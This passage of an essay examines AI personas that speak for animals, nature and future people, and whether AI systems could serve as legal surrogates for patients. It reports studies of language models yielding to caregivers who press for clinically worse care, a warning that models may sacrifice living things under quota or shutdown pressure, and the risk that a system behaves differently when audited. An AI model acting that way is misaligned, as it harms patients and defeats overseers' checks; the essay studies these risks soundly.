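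Some guardianship safeguards can also apply to a surrogate for future generations. The surrogate should have no financial stake in the wall or in the AI system that recommends it, should report regularly, and should answer to an independent body. Other people should be able to challenge the surrogate in court. But no one can assess the capacity of people who do not exist, ask them what they think, or let them apply to end the arrangement.

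Future people cannot object, so someone else should have the job of objecting for them. A second official could examine the surrogate's case for the wall and argue that the surrogate has misread what people in 2100 will need. Both officials should have a right to information like the Israeli commissioner's, covering the AI system's forecasts, discount rate and rejected options. An AI persona of someone born in 2100 could not replace the second official, because it would have no more access to that person's wishes than the officials do.

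If the government then builds the wall, it should also set aside money for changing the plan. Otherwise later residents may have the legal right to move the city but not the money to do it.

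## AI voices for animals, nature and future people

An AI persona is a language model that someone has instructed or trained to speak as an absent party. Developers have already built personas of a koala, a beluga whale and people's future children. At a hearing on sea defences, a persona could speak as Maya, a person born in 2100, describing the floods in her street and answering the committee's questions.

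### Where a persona's views come from

The simplest method is to write instructions for the model. Tran, Tirado Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning*, did this to create a talking koala for discussions about bushfires. Their instructions drew on interviews with experts and set the koala's identity, tone, limits and range of knowledge. A developer can also connect the model to a collection of documents, such as surveys of a river's fish. Software then finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. A third method is to train the model further on texts about the absent party.

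P4 would use similar methods, but it could learn from the patient's own emails. Because koalas don't write, a koala's persona depends on what people have written about koalas and on what the developer chose to include.

Participedia's *Nature Perspectives* describes an organisation that lets museum visitors talk to AI versions of specimens. It builds each "digital mind" from scientific knowledge and, where possible, the individual's life history, then adds desires and fears to make the character distinct. The personas are supposed to mention scientific uncertainty. But the organisation has also made personas of a rock and a particle of light, whose desires and fears can only have come from people.

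Other choices are hidden in the software. Stanford HAI's *When AI Imagines a Tree* discusses simulated characters whose memory ranks events partly by importance. A language model scores breakfast low and a romantic break-up high. Those scores might not suit a dairy cow, for which breakfast may be the main event of the morning.

### Four roles for an AI voice

Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024), in *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, proposed using AI to present the interests of nature, animals and future people when others make decisions that affect them. They called its output "AI Voice". They also separated the right to voice, which lets a system offer views, from the right to decide, which gives four possible roles:

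| Role | Can it offer views? | Can it decide? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | No | No | Reserve time on an agenda for future people's concerns |
| Consultant | Yes | No | Advise on how a growing city would affect local ecosystems |
| Optimizer | No | Yes | Divide a conservation budget among projects |
| Collaborator | Yes | Yes | Propose policies to a wildlife board and vote on them |

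The facilitator and the optimizer are less neutral than they look. A facilitator that allots the river five minutes has some influence over the outcome. Somebody also has to choose the optimizer's goal, which can introduce the subjective bias that Scheuermann and Aristidou thought an optimizer could avoid. A system told to save as many species as possible may fund different projects from one told to protect as much habitat as possible.

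They recommended three safeguards: experts and affected people should help develop the system and check its output, developers should disclose its purpose and training data, and users should learn enough about AI to question it. These would catch many factual errors, such as a persona's mistakes about the river's fish, which an ecologist could correct. But an ecologist cannot check the persona's claims about what the river wants, and the people of 2100 cannot check what an AI says for them now.

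### What personas change

Researchers have mostly tested AI personas that can speak but not vote. For *Exploring a biocentric LLM-based assistant in environmental decision-making*, Felix, Correia and Pedroso-Roussado (2026) trained a language model on ecological data about the Tagus Estuary in Portugal. Participants chose a site for an imaginary university campus with advice from either this assistant or one that put human interests first.

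The estuary's assistant did not significantly change where people chose to build, but those who used it reflected more on the environment when they explained their choice. ITI's *Can AI Speak for Nature?*, a summary from the researchers' institute, adds that they thought more about ecological trade-offs. This could matter in a real planning process, where opponents can hold officials to their stated reasons. But participants may simply have borrowed the assistant's arguments to make a choice they already preferred sound greener. The study also compared two assistants with each other, so it cannot show how either compares with no advice.

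A larger experiment found that personas affected people's feelings more than their decisions. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, gave US parents two climate scenarios for 2050, one with limited climate action and one with strong policies. Parents read either a factual report, AI-written letters from a stranger living in 2050, or AI-written letters that seemed to come from their own child.

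Among the 1,654 parents who read both scenarios, the letters increased empathy for future generations. They had no detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies, or on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Letters from the parents' own children worked no better than letters from strangers. In an exploratory analysis, both kinds also seemed to make parents think the good outcome was less likely.

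The experiment could have missed a modest effect on donations. Donation rates were three to four percentage points higher with the letters, but the 95% confidence intervals ran from a fall of two points to a rise of nine or ten. The letters may also have discouraged some parents from reading on, since 659 parents read both scenarios in the report, compared with 515 and 480 for the two kinds of letter. If those who finished the letters were unusually interested in the subject, the comparison was biased in the letters' favour. Even so, support for the policies did not rise.

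Conversation may work better than a letter. In *OceanChat*, Pataranutaporn, Doudkin and Maes (2025) assigned 900 people to read a scientific text, read a sea animal's story, or chat with an AI beluga whale, jellyfish or seahorse. Chatting increased people's intentions to behave sustainably more than reading did, but had little effect on their support for climate policy. The increase in intentions may have little to do with hearing from an animal. The characters also used techniques from behavioural psychology and ended with an urgent call to protect the sea, and no group talked to an ordinary chatbot that did the same.

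Personas can also change what a group talks about. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried this at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how to make their university more sustainable. The students were already committed to the cause, and the assembly included no staff or local business owners. In a one-hour session, the tool worked as follows:

1. It transcribed small groups' discussions as they drafted questions for a panel of experts.
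2. GPT-4o used the transcript to invent three people whose views were missing, each with a biography.
3. The group picked one of them and read what that person disagreed with and thought the discussion had overlooked.
4. The tool could then suggest a question that the person might ask the panel.

Two groups later proposed questions about small businesses that closely resembled the personas' suggestions. Students said the tool prompted them to discuss missing perspectives, though they rejected most of its questions, and some found them too general. Students also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them. But the tool may not have been the cause, because they had spent the day in other discussions and the study had no control group.

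Some of the disagreement that the tool introduced came from the researchers' prompts, which required at least one persona with little interest in sustainability, asked each persona what it disagreed with, and told the model not to be too polite. Such prompts are a sensible way to challenge a like-minded group, but the personas' objections are not evidence of what local business owners think. Fulay and Roy acknowledged that they had not consulted the kinds of people the personas portrayed.

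### How accurate personas are

Business owners could have answered for themselves. Research that Fulay and Roy cited found that language models predict some groups' survey answers reasonably well, but do worse on minority views and tend to caricature the people they portray. According to a later version of *The Empty Chair*, the students also questioned whether models could accurately describe different groups' perspectives, especially those of underrepresented groups.

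Governments are nevertheless becoming interested in simulated public opinion because it is quick and cheap. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* warns that policymakers have no guidance on what to do when a model works better for some populations than for others.

Models predict a person's answers better when they are given much more information about that person. Developers cannot do this for someone born in 2100, and all they can add about a cow is a human's description of it. The errors researchers find for living groups of people therefore give us reason to expect errors about animals, nature and future people too, even though nobody can measure most of those errors.

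AI models can also have biases about animals and nature. Iglesias-Blanco and Baldassarri (2023) found that a language model and an image-captioning system were biased towards human interests. In a simple test from October 2023, described in the magazine Nautilus, researchers asked GPT-4 about the ethics of a farmer poisoning a neighbour's animals. GPT-4 usually mentioned the harm to the neighbour but not the animals' suffering, unless the animals were cats or dogs.

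By November 2025, ChatGPT listed the suffering of poisoned fish as an issue. When asked for the world's ten most pressing ethical problems, GPT-5.1 included animal welfare in six of ten attempts, but never in the top three. Models still readily gave recipes for any meat except cat and dog, and the researchers saw this as a bias against other animals.

These were small tests on models that have since been replaced, and many people would not accept that a chicken recipe shows bias. Still, the change over two years is a problem for anyone who wants a persona to speak for cows. Even though cows had not changed, a cow persona running on the 2025 model would probably have argued differently from one running on the 2023 model.

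Developers can also change a model's attitudes on purpose. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) describes training models on texts about how humans and ecosystems depend on each other and how AI depends on both. In one test, a trained model declined an application for insurance or finance that the original model had approved, and it generally kept declining when told to greenwash. Another developer could presumably train a model to favour mining. Instructions from whoever runs the model also affect its behaviour. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) warns that a model that protects living things in an obvious dilemma may sacrifice them when it has a quota to meet or is threatened with shutdown.

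People can check some of an AI persona's claims even if the party it represents cannot answer. Ecologists know which trees koalas eat, so they can check a koala persona's claims about food. Researchers could ask a cow persona to predict the results of a new choice test, then run the test with real cows. If it predicted well, people would have some reason to trust it about similar choices, though a farmer would do better to use the cows' own choices.

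Researchers could also roughly test an AI voice for future people by training a model only on texts written before 1950, having it speak for people living in 2026, and comparing its answers with what people now say. The model would probably predict that we want clean water but get much else wrong. Even a good result would not show that today's models can speak for people in 2100, since the next 74 years may bring different changes. No test could confirm a persona's claim that a river wants to flow freely, because as far as anyone knows, a river doesn't want anything.

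### The ventriloquism objection

A ventriloquist speaks through a puppet, and critics can argue that a persona's designer does much the same:

1. What a persona says about the absent party's wishes comes from human texts and the designer's choices.
2. Speaking in the first person presents those views as the absent party's own.
3. People give more weight to what someone says about their own wishes than to an outsider's opinion of them.
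4. Therefore the persona lends the designer's opinion an authority it has not earned.

Even supporters of speaking for nature accept something close to the first premise. *Would the Trees Dim the Lights?* (2023) suggests that designers treat a tree as a rational agent in order to predict what it would do. It concedes that the resulting perspective will "inevitably be imbued with the perspective of the designer". It also raises the question of how a forest's perspective might conflict with a single tree's. A designer who gives a voice to the tree but not the forest may therefore favor one side in a decision about thinning the forest.

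There is little evidence for the third premise so far. The parents who read letters from their future children did not become more supportive of climate policy. Some of the 15 researchers who talked to the koala in Tran and colleagues' workshop said it "didn't feel like an advocate" and asked how anyone could check its claims. But nothing depended on their answers, and members of a real planning committee might find it harder to contradict a witness introduced as the river, particularly if the local newspaper was reporting the hearing.

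Defenders of personas can reply that human spokespeople also speak for those who cannot correct them. DemocracyNext, a research institute, describes European projects in which people speak as soil, plants or rivers. In one French project, each member takes on a species, studies it in the field and helps draft proposals for protecting biodiversity. Atmos' *What Happens When an Otter, a Crab, and a Damselfly* (2026) covers another interspecies council in Europe. Official commissioners speak for future generations, whose representation Setälä expects to remain inadequate.

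AI personas may have some advantages over human spokespeople. Fulay and Roy developed their tool after watching students at an earlier assembly struggle to play assigned characters convincingly. A developer can also publish a persona's instructions so that critics can change them and see how its answers differ.

The reply shows that the problem is older than AI, but that is a reason to limit human role-play too. DemocracyNext itself warns that humans must not use such exercises to claim legitimacy for decisions on nature's behalf. Human spokespeople are also easier to question than AI personas. A committee can ask the man who speaks for the otter whether he owns a fishery, but the persona's developer may not be there to answer. And if hundreds of councils bought the same river persona, one company's opinions could be presented at every hearing, whereas human spokespeople would often disagree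 with one another.

### A brief instead of a voice

An AI system can avoid much of this objection by writing a brief that argues for the absent party without pretending to be that party. A persona of the dairy cow might say, "I long to feel grass under my feet." In a brief, the system could instead report that cows in an experiment pushed as hard to reach pasture as to reach fresh feed, that this cow went outside on 41 of the 50 days when the gate was open (an invented figure), and what access to pasture would cost the farm. The farmer could dispute each of these claims but would have little basis for disputing the longing expressed by the persona.

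Two projects take this approach. The *More-than-Human Policy Reader* uses a language model to examine environmental impact assessments through six lenses, including timescale and how species depend on one another, and compares the assessments with biodiversity records. The *AI Librarian for Ecological Archives*, a project with the public body Natural Resources Wales, turns environmental documents into records that planners can cite. People chose the six lenses and the documents, so neither tool is neutral. But the lenses are stated openly, so critics can point out what they omit.

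Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, draw a similar distinction for citizens' assemblies. They worry about simulated stakeholders replacing testimony from people with real experience, and prefer AI that points out perspectives the group has missed or strong objections it has not answered. One student in the Empty Chair trial likewise suggested that the tool should just "bring up missing points". Although a cow cannot testify, an AI persona speaking for her could still displace testimony from the vet who examines her every month.

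Supporters of first-person speech may answer that committees ignore briefs. A character can make a distant problem feel real, as one student found when a persona's biography suggested "a sort of real person that has a real problem". This might reduce neglect of future people's interests, though the trials so far show more effect on empathy and stated reasons than on decisions. First-person speech does not reduce the risk of misreading those interests, and could increase it, because a moving story can make a guess sound like testimony.

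First-person speech by an AI is easier to defend in a museum, where nobody is making a decision, although Participedia found no completed evaluations showing long-term effects on visitors' behaviour or on conservation. At a hearing, it can hinder discussion. People in the koala workshop hesitated to speak while the AI was answering, so they talked less to one another.

If the committee planning the sea defences still wants to hear from Maya, it should first read the brief, publish her instructions and name a person who will be responsible for what she says. It should also hear from more than one character, as the koala workshop's participants suggested for animals. Maya might want to keep the old harbour, while a man from a village along the coast might complain that her wall floods his home.

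## Whether an AI system may be the surrogate

An AI surrogate would have the power to decide, for example, whether to accept or refuse a ventilator for the woman in the care home. Doctors would have to treat its answer much as they now treat her daughter's. By contrast, Maya could speak at the hearing on the sea defences, but the committee would still decide by vote.

### What the statutes allow

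Nobody in Utah can appoint an AI system to make their health care decisions. Utah Code requires appointed agents and default surrogates to be "individuals", which it defines as adults or emancipated minors. It doesn't say that an adult must be human, presumably because nobody thought that necessary. The Uniform Law Commission's comments on the model act mention the word "individual" only as a way to exclude children. Nebraska's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, explicitly requires an agent or surrogate to be a "natural person", the legal term for a human being.

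The rules for guardians are looser. The model act defines a guardian as a "person" whom a court appoints under other law, and its definition of a person includes businesses, charities and public agencies. A company might therefore try to become a guardian and let its software make the decisions, but it would still answer to the court for them. Under England's Mental Capacity Act, an attorney or deputy for care and treatment must be an individual aged 18 or over, so a company cannot take that role. A trust corporation may manage only someone's property and money.

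Some states have also denied AI legal personhood, the status of having legal rights and duties. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars government bodies from recognising AI, animals, plants, land or the weather as legal persons. The code's definition of personhood covers the legal status of companies as well as humans. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces such laws to Idaho, where the law's sponsor warned in 2022 of orangutans having rights and trees owning themselves.

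AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts four states with bans, including North Dakota and Tennessee. That count may be too high, because Liebman reads North Dakota's law as a general definition of "person" for interpreting statutes, and FastDemocracy's *HB 849* describes Tennessee's 2026 law in similar terms.

The bans matter less here than they seem to, because software still wouldn't be an adult if Utah repealed its ban. They mainly stop judges from stretching the word "person" to cover software, for example in a guardianship statute. The Ohio General Assembly's bill, *H. B. No. 469*, would also stop AI systems from serving as company directors or managers. According to Fox News, its sponsor wants to keep AI from holding power of attorney or making medical decisions for people, but the bill as introduced never mentions powers of attorney.

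None of these laws shows that an AI surrogate is impossible in principle. Under what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that the law gives rights or duties to, which is how companies qualify. A legislature could give AI systems the power to make certain medical decisions and no other legal power.

### Whether the daughter may hand over the decision

The daughter could also bypass these rules by typing the facts into a chatbot and doing whatever it recommends. Utah's act has no clause on delegation, but its wording suggests she may not do this. When her mother's wishes are unknown, the daughter must act on her own "determination" of her mother's best interest. The Commission's comments add that surrogates must use reasonable care, diligence and prudence. Asking an AI system about the risks of a ventilator could be part of that diligence, but if the daughter copies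 its answer onto the form without considering it, she hasn't made the determination the act requires.

The act lets a physician acting as surrogate for a patient who has no one else to decide for them rely on an ethics committee's view of the patient's best interest if the patient's wishes are unknown. The act has no similar clause for software.

Trust law has dealt with delegation for longer. Trustees traditionally had to make discretionary decisions themselves. The US Uniform Trust Code now lets them delegate whatever a prudent trustee could properly delegate, if they choose the delegate carefully, set the terms and review the work. England's Trustee Act 2000 is a more useful guide for surrogates. Under it, trustees of a family trust may hire a manager to invest the money but can't let the manager choose which relatives receive it. By analogy, the daughter could have an AI system search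 her mother's records or compare nursing homes, but she would decide about the ventilator herself.

Unlike a chatbot, the investment manager in this analogy owes duties to the trust and can be sued. Utah protects surrogates who make a good-faith effort to follow the rules, so a daughter who trusted a faulty program might not be liable either. Her mother would then have a claim only if a company were legally responsible for the program.

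Her mother could have changed the position in advance, because Utah lets adults leave instructions about how others should make decisions for them. She could have appointed her daughter and told her to follow a particular AI system, and the daughter would probably have had to comply. This comes close to an AI surrogate under existing law, but a human would still hold the power to decide and could notice if the system broke down.

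### Who would owe the duties of a surrogate

Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that when an AI system takes on a fiduciary role such as a surrogate's, the duties should fall on its deployer, the business that offers it to vulnerable people. Whether the duties arise would depend on how the business markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself, and how people rely on it. The deployer would owe loyalty, care and confidentiality, and could not disclaim these duties in its terms of service. Marks thinks courts can impose them without new legislation.

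In *Artificial Fiduciaries*, Li proposes assigning duties to the AI system itself. Li's main example is a company board where AI directors work alongside people and are free of the ties that compromise human directors. Drawing on the law professor Eugene Volokh, Li argues that we should ask whether a system can achieve what a fiduciary is legally meant to achieve, rather than whether it fits the theoretical definition.

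That is a sensible way to judge performance, but it doesn't help a patient whom the system has harmed. A duty does little for her if whoever owes it has no money and nothing to lose. Marks's approach gives her someone to sue, but Marks writes about the relationship between an AI system and its user. A surrogate system's user might be the daughter or a doctor, so the deployer would have to owe its duties to the patient, even if she had never used the system.

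### Five roles

*Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) describes two hypothetical products built on much the same software. Patients who use one of them, CareDecider, answer some questions and sign a power of attorney naming the program as their proxy. In one example, a doctor enters the prognosis of a woman who is in a coma after a car accident. CareDecider reports with 94% confidence that she would want artificial feeding and other aggressive treatment. One reason is that she is strongly religious, and 97% of strongly religious users want life-sustaining treatment in all circumstances.

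The other product, PrefList, uses its model only to choose questions for patients who can still answer. Doctors see the patient's answers and never see a prediction. The same software can therefore have very different power, depending on what people let it do:

| Role | What the system does about a ventilator | What a human does |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Finds an old letter about life support, or estimates the patient's choice | Weighs this with everything else |
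| Adviser | Recommends accepting or refusing, with reasons | Decides |
| Advocate | Makes the case for the patient and challenges the other side's reasons | Answers the challenge, then decides |
| Decider subject to sign-off | Makes a decision that needs approval | Approves or blocks it |
| Sole decider | Makes a decision that takes effect at once | Carries it out |

CareDecider is hard to classify because it has the legal title of a proxy but produces only a probability. Someone still has to decide what happens when that probability is 55%. If the hospital sets the threshold for acting, it makes part of the decision.

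Human sign-off can also be an empty formality, as when a doctor has to review forty decisions an hour and never blocks one. A hospital could test for this by inserting deliberately wrong decisions and counting how many the doctor catches. It should also require active approval, because a decision that takes effect unless someone objects by noon may go through without anyone looking at it.

### The patient with nobody

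The case for an AI decider is strongest when the alternative is a stranger. Suppose a 74-year-old man who lives alone arrives at a Utah hospital after a severe stroke. He can't communicate or swallow safely, and the doctors need a decision about long-term tube feeding. Under Utah's act, the case would go as follows:

1. A qualified clinician examines him and finds that he lacks capacity, even with help.
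2. Staff make their best efforts to find an appointed agent, a guardian, a relative or a friend who knows his values. They find nobody.
3. The clinician in charge proposes an outside physician as surrogate, and the ethics committee agrees. This physician may not be treating the man or be under the clinician's authority. Staff must tell him who it is and that he may object.
4. The physician looks for evidence of his wishes. If there is none, she decides by his best interests.

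An AI system could help most at the last step. The physician has never met the man and may have only half an hour. With lawful access to his records, a system could search fifteen years of clinic notes and might find that he twice left hospital early but always accepted treatment that would get him home to his dog. It could also repeat the search whenever his condition changed.

An AI system that a public body chose and paid for might also be more independent of the hospital than a doctor whom the hospital selected. The Commission's comments say that one job of a surrogate is to act as a check on health professionals, and warn that professionals who can choose among surrogates may pick one who shares their views. The model act's list of default surrogates does not include a doctor selected by the hospital, so Utah added the clause itself.

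A supporter could go on to argue that the system should decide:

1. Somebody must decide for the man.
2. The usual reasons for wanting a particular human are that he chose her, or that she knows him and cares about him. None of them applies to the physician.
3. The system could draw on more information about him than she could, and would gain nothing from freeing his bed.
4. Therefore the system should decide.

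A good system might satisfy the third premise, but the conclusion still doesn't follow, because the physician can read what the system found. Taking the decision away from her helps the man only if her judgment makes the result worse.

An AI system deciding alone might sometimes do better than a physician who sees its decisions. In the *JAMA Network Open* study described earlier, participants were less likely to recommend life-sustaining treatment for a patient with dementia even when the patient had requested it in writing. A system that reliably followed such requests would have avoided that. But a physician might also notice that a clinic note belongs to another patient, or that the man pulls away whenever someone mentions the tube. A fair trial would compare the system's decisions alone with the decisions a physician reaches after seeing them. Supporters of letting the system decide alone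 need evidence from such a trial, not just evidence that it does better than an unaided physician.

Quick decisions don't require an AI surrogate either. The law already lets doctors treat some patients without consent, as in emergencies, and Utah's outside physician can act without the long wait for a guardian.

Sign-off would be easier to defend if no outside physician were available. The system might choose a few weeks of tube feeding, a doctor would approve it, and staff would keep looking for someone who knew the man. They could stop the feeding if they learned he would have refused it. A decision to let him die should wait for a human surrogate, because nobody could reverse it.

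### Whether anyone would pay for a bad decision

Penalties for abusing power over a helpless person serve several purposes. One is to remove a bad surrogate, and this may be easier with software than with a human guardian, since a court can order the hospital to switch it off. It is therefore too simple to argue, as critics may, that such power is safe only if its holder faces penalties, and so should not go to a program that nobody can jail or strip of savings.

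Compensation has to come from someone with money. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has addressed the matter, so responsibility for harm must fall on people or companies. Responsibility is harder to assign when a system behaves in ways that neither its maker nor its user foresaw. Legislators could deal with much of this difficulty by making the deployer pay without proof of fault and requiring it to carry insurance.

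Deterrence is less certain. AI Frontiers describes the argument that an advanced AI agent with its own goals might obey the law to avoid losing money or computing power, even if it wasn't conscious. The article says that nobody yet knows whether this would work, and that today's language models probably shouldn't have legal personhood. For now, the company would have to be the one threatened with penalties.

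The objection also sets a higher standard for AI than for families, since Utah excuses relatives who make honest mistakes. It is a better argument for requiring a solvent company to accept liability for the system than for a ban. Ohio's bill, however, would hold the "owner or user" who employed the AI responsible for harm, and developers would be liable mainly for defects or negligence. A daughter who relied on a faulty system might therefore be held responsible as its user.

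### Whose wishes the system follows

An AI surrogate might favour the interests of its developer or the developer's customers. A hospital that loses money on long stays would have a reason to buy a system that often recommends stopping treatment. The law could forbid such arrangements and require the developer to publish the system's instructions. It is harder to protect the patient from whoever is typing to the system, since that person could influence its decision by what they write.

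*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, October 2026) reports on how easily caregivers can sway AI advisers. Its 450 cases draw on clinical guidelines and professional reference works and are split equally among older adults, children and animals. A simulated caregiver asked a language model, acting as a doctor or vet, what care to provide. In some conversations the caregiver stated no preference. In others, with the same medical facts, the caregiver wanted a clinically worse option and pressed for it for up to five turns.

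When the caregiver first asked neutrally, five of the six main models gave appropriate advice in 88–96% of cases. The researchers then looked at how often each model went on to give inappropriate advice in the cases it had answered well:

| Model | Caregiver with no stated preference | Caregiver who wanted the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
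| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

The caregiver's manner mattered much less than the request. Showing distress or claiming to know the patient best, for example, had little effect unless the caregiver also asked for worse care. When the caregiver both asked for worse care and stressed practical difficulties, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose to 65.2%.

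The most telling test for surrogacy used 112 of the cases about older adults, with either the patient or the patient's adult child asking for the worse option. The request increased inappropriate advice by 35.4 percentage points when it came from the patient and 33.4 when it came from the child, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A surrogate should treat these requests differently, because a capable patient's right to make poor choices doesn't pass to her children. Questions about what the patient wanted were also rare when a caregiver was pressing for worse care. They appeared in 12.6% of the replies in which the models' advice first became inappropriate, and in 17.5% of the final replies in conversations where the advice stayed appropriate.

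The size of the effect is uncertain. Another language model rated the advice. Two medical trainees who reviewed a sample also found more failures under pressure, but the increases were 20.0 and 16.7 points, compared with 46.7 in the model's ratings. Real caregivers may give up sooner than simulated ones. The study also had no human comparison, and doctors too give in to insistent relatives.

In the children's cases, Mishra and colleagues found that telling the models to put appropriate care for the patient first helped somewhat. When the caregiver had a persuasive manner and asked for worse care, Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate fell from 56.7% to 42.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 40.1% to 32.4%. Newer models may do better still, but a developer that wants its system to act as a surrogate should have to demonstrate this.

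Developers could also prevent anyone from arguing with the system by giving it only the medical record and a form. That would block pressure from the daughter but also exclude what she knows about her mother. A safer design might have a nurse record the daughter's memories separately from her requests.

### One flaw in thousands of decisions

A flawed AI system could repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas a bad guardian harms only the people in their care. For instance, a system might read "no heroics" in old medical notes as a refusal of antibiotics.

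This can make an AI system more dangerous even if it is no less accurate on average. Suppose 1,000 different strangers each decide for one patient, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. About 100 patients will get the wrong decision, and the total will rarely be far from that. Now suppose one system decides for all 1,000. It is normally wrong 5% of the time, but there is a one-in-ten chance that an update has introduced a flaw that makes it wrong 55% of the time:

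expected errors = (0.9 × 50) + (0.1 × 550) = 100

The average is the same, but the system carries a one-in-ten risk of 550 wrong decisions.

Defenders can reply that people share prejudices too, so their errors aren't really independent. A shared software flaw may also be easier to find and fix. A hospital can rerun old cases after each update and look for changed answers, which it can't do with relatives. This reply is persuasive for mistakes that staff can reverse, but less persuasive for withdrawing ventilators, because the patients will have died before anyone fixes the flaw.

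Using one company's system to check another's may help less than it seems. Under pressure from caregivers, three of the models that Mishra and colleagues tested did worst on decisions about support, rehabilitation and safety, and a fourth did second worst on them. Both GPT-5.6 models did worst on nutrition and hydration, the category closest to the man's feeding tube. Two systems with the same weakness could agree on a bad decision. Regulators could limit how many patients any one system decides for, and require human approval for irreversible decisions.

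### Who lives with the decision and who can check it

One objection to an AI surrogate is that it won't have to live with its decision, as a daughter deciding for her mother would. Having to live with the decision may make the daughter more careful, but it may also lead her to prolong treatment because she would feel guilty about stopping it, or to stop it because she is exhausted. The objection has some force when the patient has a loving family. It has much less when the patient has nobody, because an outside physician who decides for him won't bear the consequences either.

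Still, if he recovers, he can ask the physician why she refused the tube, and she will have to face him. An AI system could generate an explanation and an apology, but no one would answer for the decision unless a named person had agreed to.

Another objection is that nobody could tell whether the system was serving the patient. He can't confirm its decisions, and its stated reasons may not be what produced them. Both problems also arise with human surrogates, who may hide their motives or misunderstand them. But auditors can run the same case through software a hundred times, changing only the cost of treatment or the identity of the person asking, which they can't do with a daughter. If the decision changes with the hospital's bill, something other than the patient's interests is affecting it.

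Such tests can expose a biased system but can't prove that a system is loyal, because the auditors may not think of the right test or the system may behave differently in an audit than in a hospital. The less auditors can verify, the stronger the case for keeping a human decision-maker.

### Who could give an AI system this power

Even an accurate, well-insured system would need authority to decide for a particular patient. An adult with capacity has the best claim to grant that authority over herself. She is allowed to appoint a brother with terrible judgment, so it seems odd to forbid her to appoint software that might do better. People who have nobody they trust to decide for them, including some participants in the ACPAgent workshops, might welcome the option.

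If Utah ever allowed AI systems to be surrogates, it could exclude any with ties to the patient's hospital or insurer, as it generally excludes a care home's staff.

A less familiar problem is that it can be hard for a person to know what she has appointed when she names an AI system as her surrogate. In Utah, a person naming an agent must recognise the agent's identity and understand the general nature of her relationship with the agent. Suppose a woman appoints an AI system in 2027 and needs it in 2041. By then the developer may have replaced the model many times, or gone bankrupt. Keeping the 2027 version would respect her choice but leave her with a surrogate 14 years out of date. She could instead approve the system's answers to a set of test cases. If an update substantially changed those answers, her appointment would lapse and a human alternate would take over.

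The patient should also be able to dismiss an AI surrogate by word or gesture after losing capacity, as patients in Utah can dismiss a default surrogate. A staff member would have to watch for her refusal, because the system might miss it.

Children, animals and future people can't make such an appointment. Nor can adults who have already lost capacity or never had it. Someone else would have to choose the AI surrogate for them, which suggests a limit:

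1. Whoever chooses is using a power they hold for the represented party's benefit.
2. They can't pass on more power than they have, and they remain responsible for how the system uses it.
3. Therefore the system can be at most their supervised delegate, and can't replace them.

A legislature could avoid this limit by appointing AI surrogates directly, just as Utah gives power to spouses whom patients never appointed. But the Commission, in its comments, justifies the list of relatives with research showing that most Americans would choose close family. Support for preference predictors doesn't show that people would choose an AI to decide for them, and animals can't be surveyed. A legislature would need a different justification, such as strong evidence that the represented parties fare better with AI surrogates.

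Parents delegate small decisions to babysitters and schools. The nine-year-old's parents might similarly let an AI system end his nightly chats when he seems tired, as long as they can overrule it. They shouldn't let it consent to surgery or to the release of his data, and the company that makes his companion shouldn't supply the system. As he grows up, he should take over more of these decisions.

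The obvious buyer of a system to represent a dairy cow is the farmer, whose interests conflict with hers. The caregiver study gives some reason to worry about this. When models gave in to a caregiver who wanted worse care, the judge rated 35–43% of the failures in veterinary cases as potentially severe, compared with 4–21% for older adults and 9–18% for children. An independent vet or public body should therefore choose the cow's system. The system could safely be allowed to cancel an extra milking when she turns away, because stopping does her no harm, but this is a much smaller power than consenting to whatever the farmer proposes.

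An AI surrogate for people born in 2100 would also raise a democratic problem. If it could decide on the sea defences, its decisions would bind living citizens who had never given it that power. It should only supply evidence and argue for future people's interests, under an official who is responsible for what it produces.

The power to appoint a system should be separate from the power to audit it, because whoever chose it may not want to admit a mistake:

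| Represented party | Who could appoint the system | Who could audit it | What could end its role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult who chose it while she had capacity | The adult, with a human alternate | A public body independent of the developer and hospital | Her refusal, a failed audit or a court order |
| Adult who never chose it | A court, or an official under a statute | The same public body | The adult's refusal, a court order, or the arrival of a suitable relative or friend |
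| Child | Parents, for small and reversible decisions | A regulator with access to the company's tests | The parents, a court or the child's growing capacity |
| Animal | An independent vet or public body | A different vet | The auditor's order, for instance after the system ignores repeated refusals |
| Future people | An independent panel | A second official | A fixed term, unless Parliament renews it |

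Audits matter most for people like the man in the hospital, who has no relatives or friends to challenge a surrogate's decision in court. The hospital may not object to a decision that frees his bed. An auditor should therefore review his case before anyone withdraws treatment, without waiting for a complaint.
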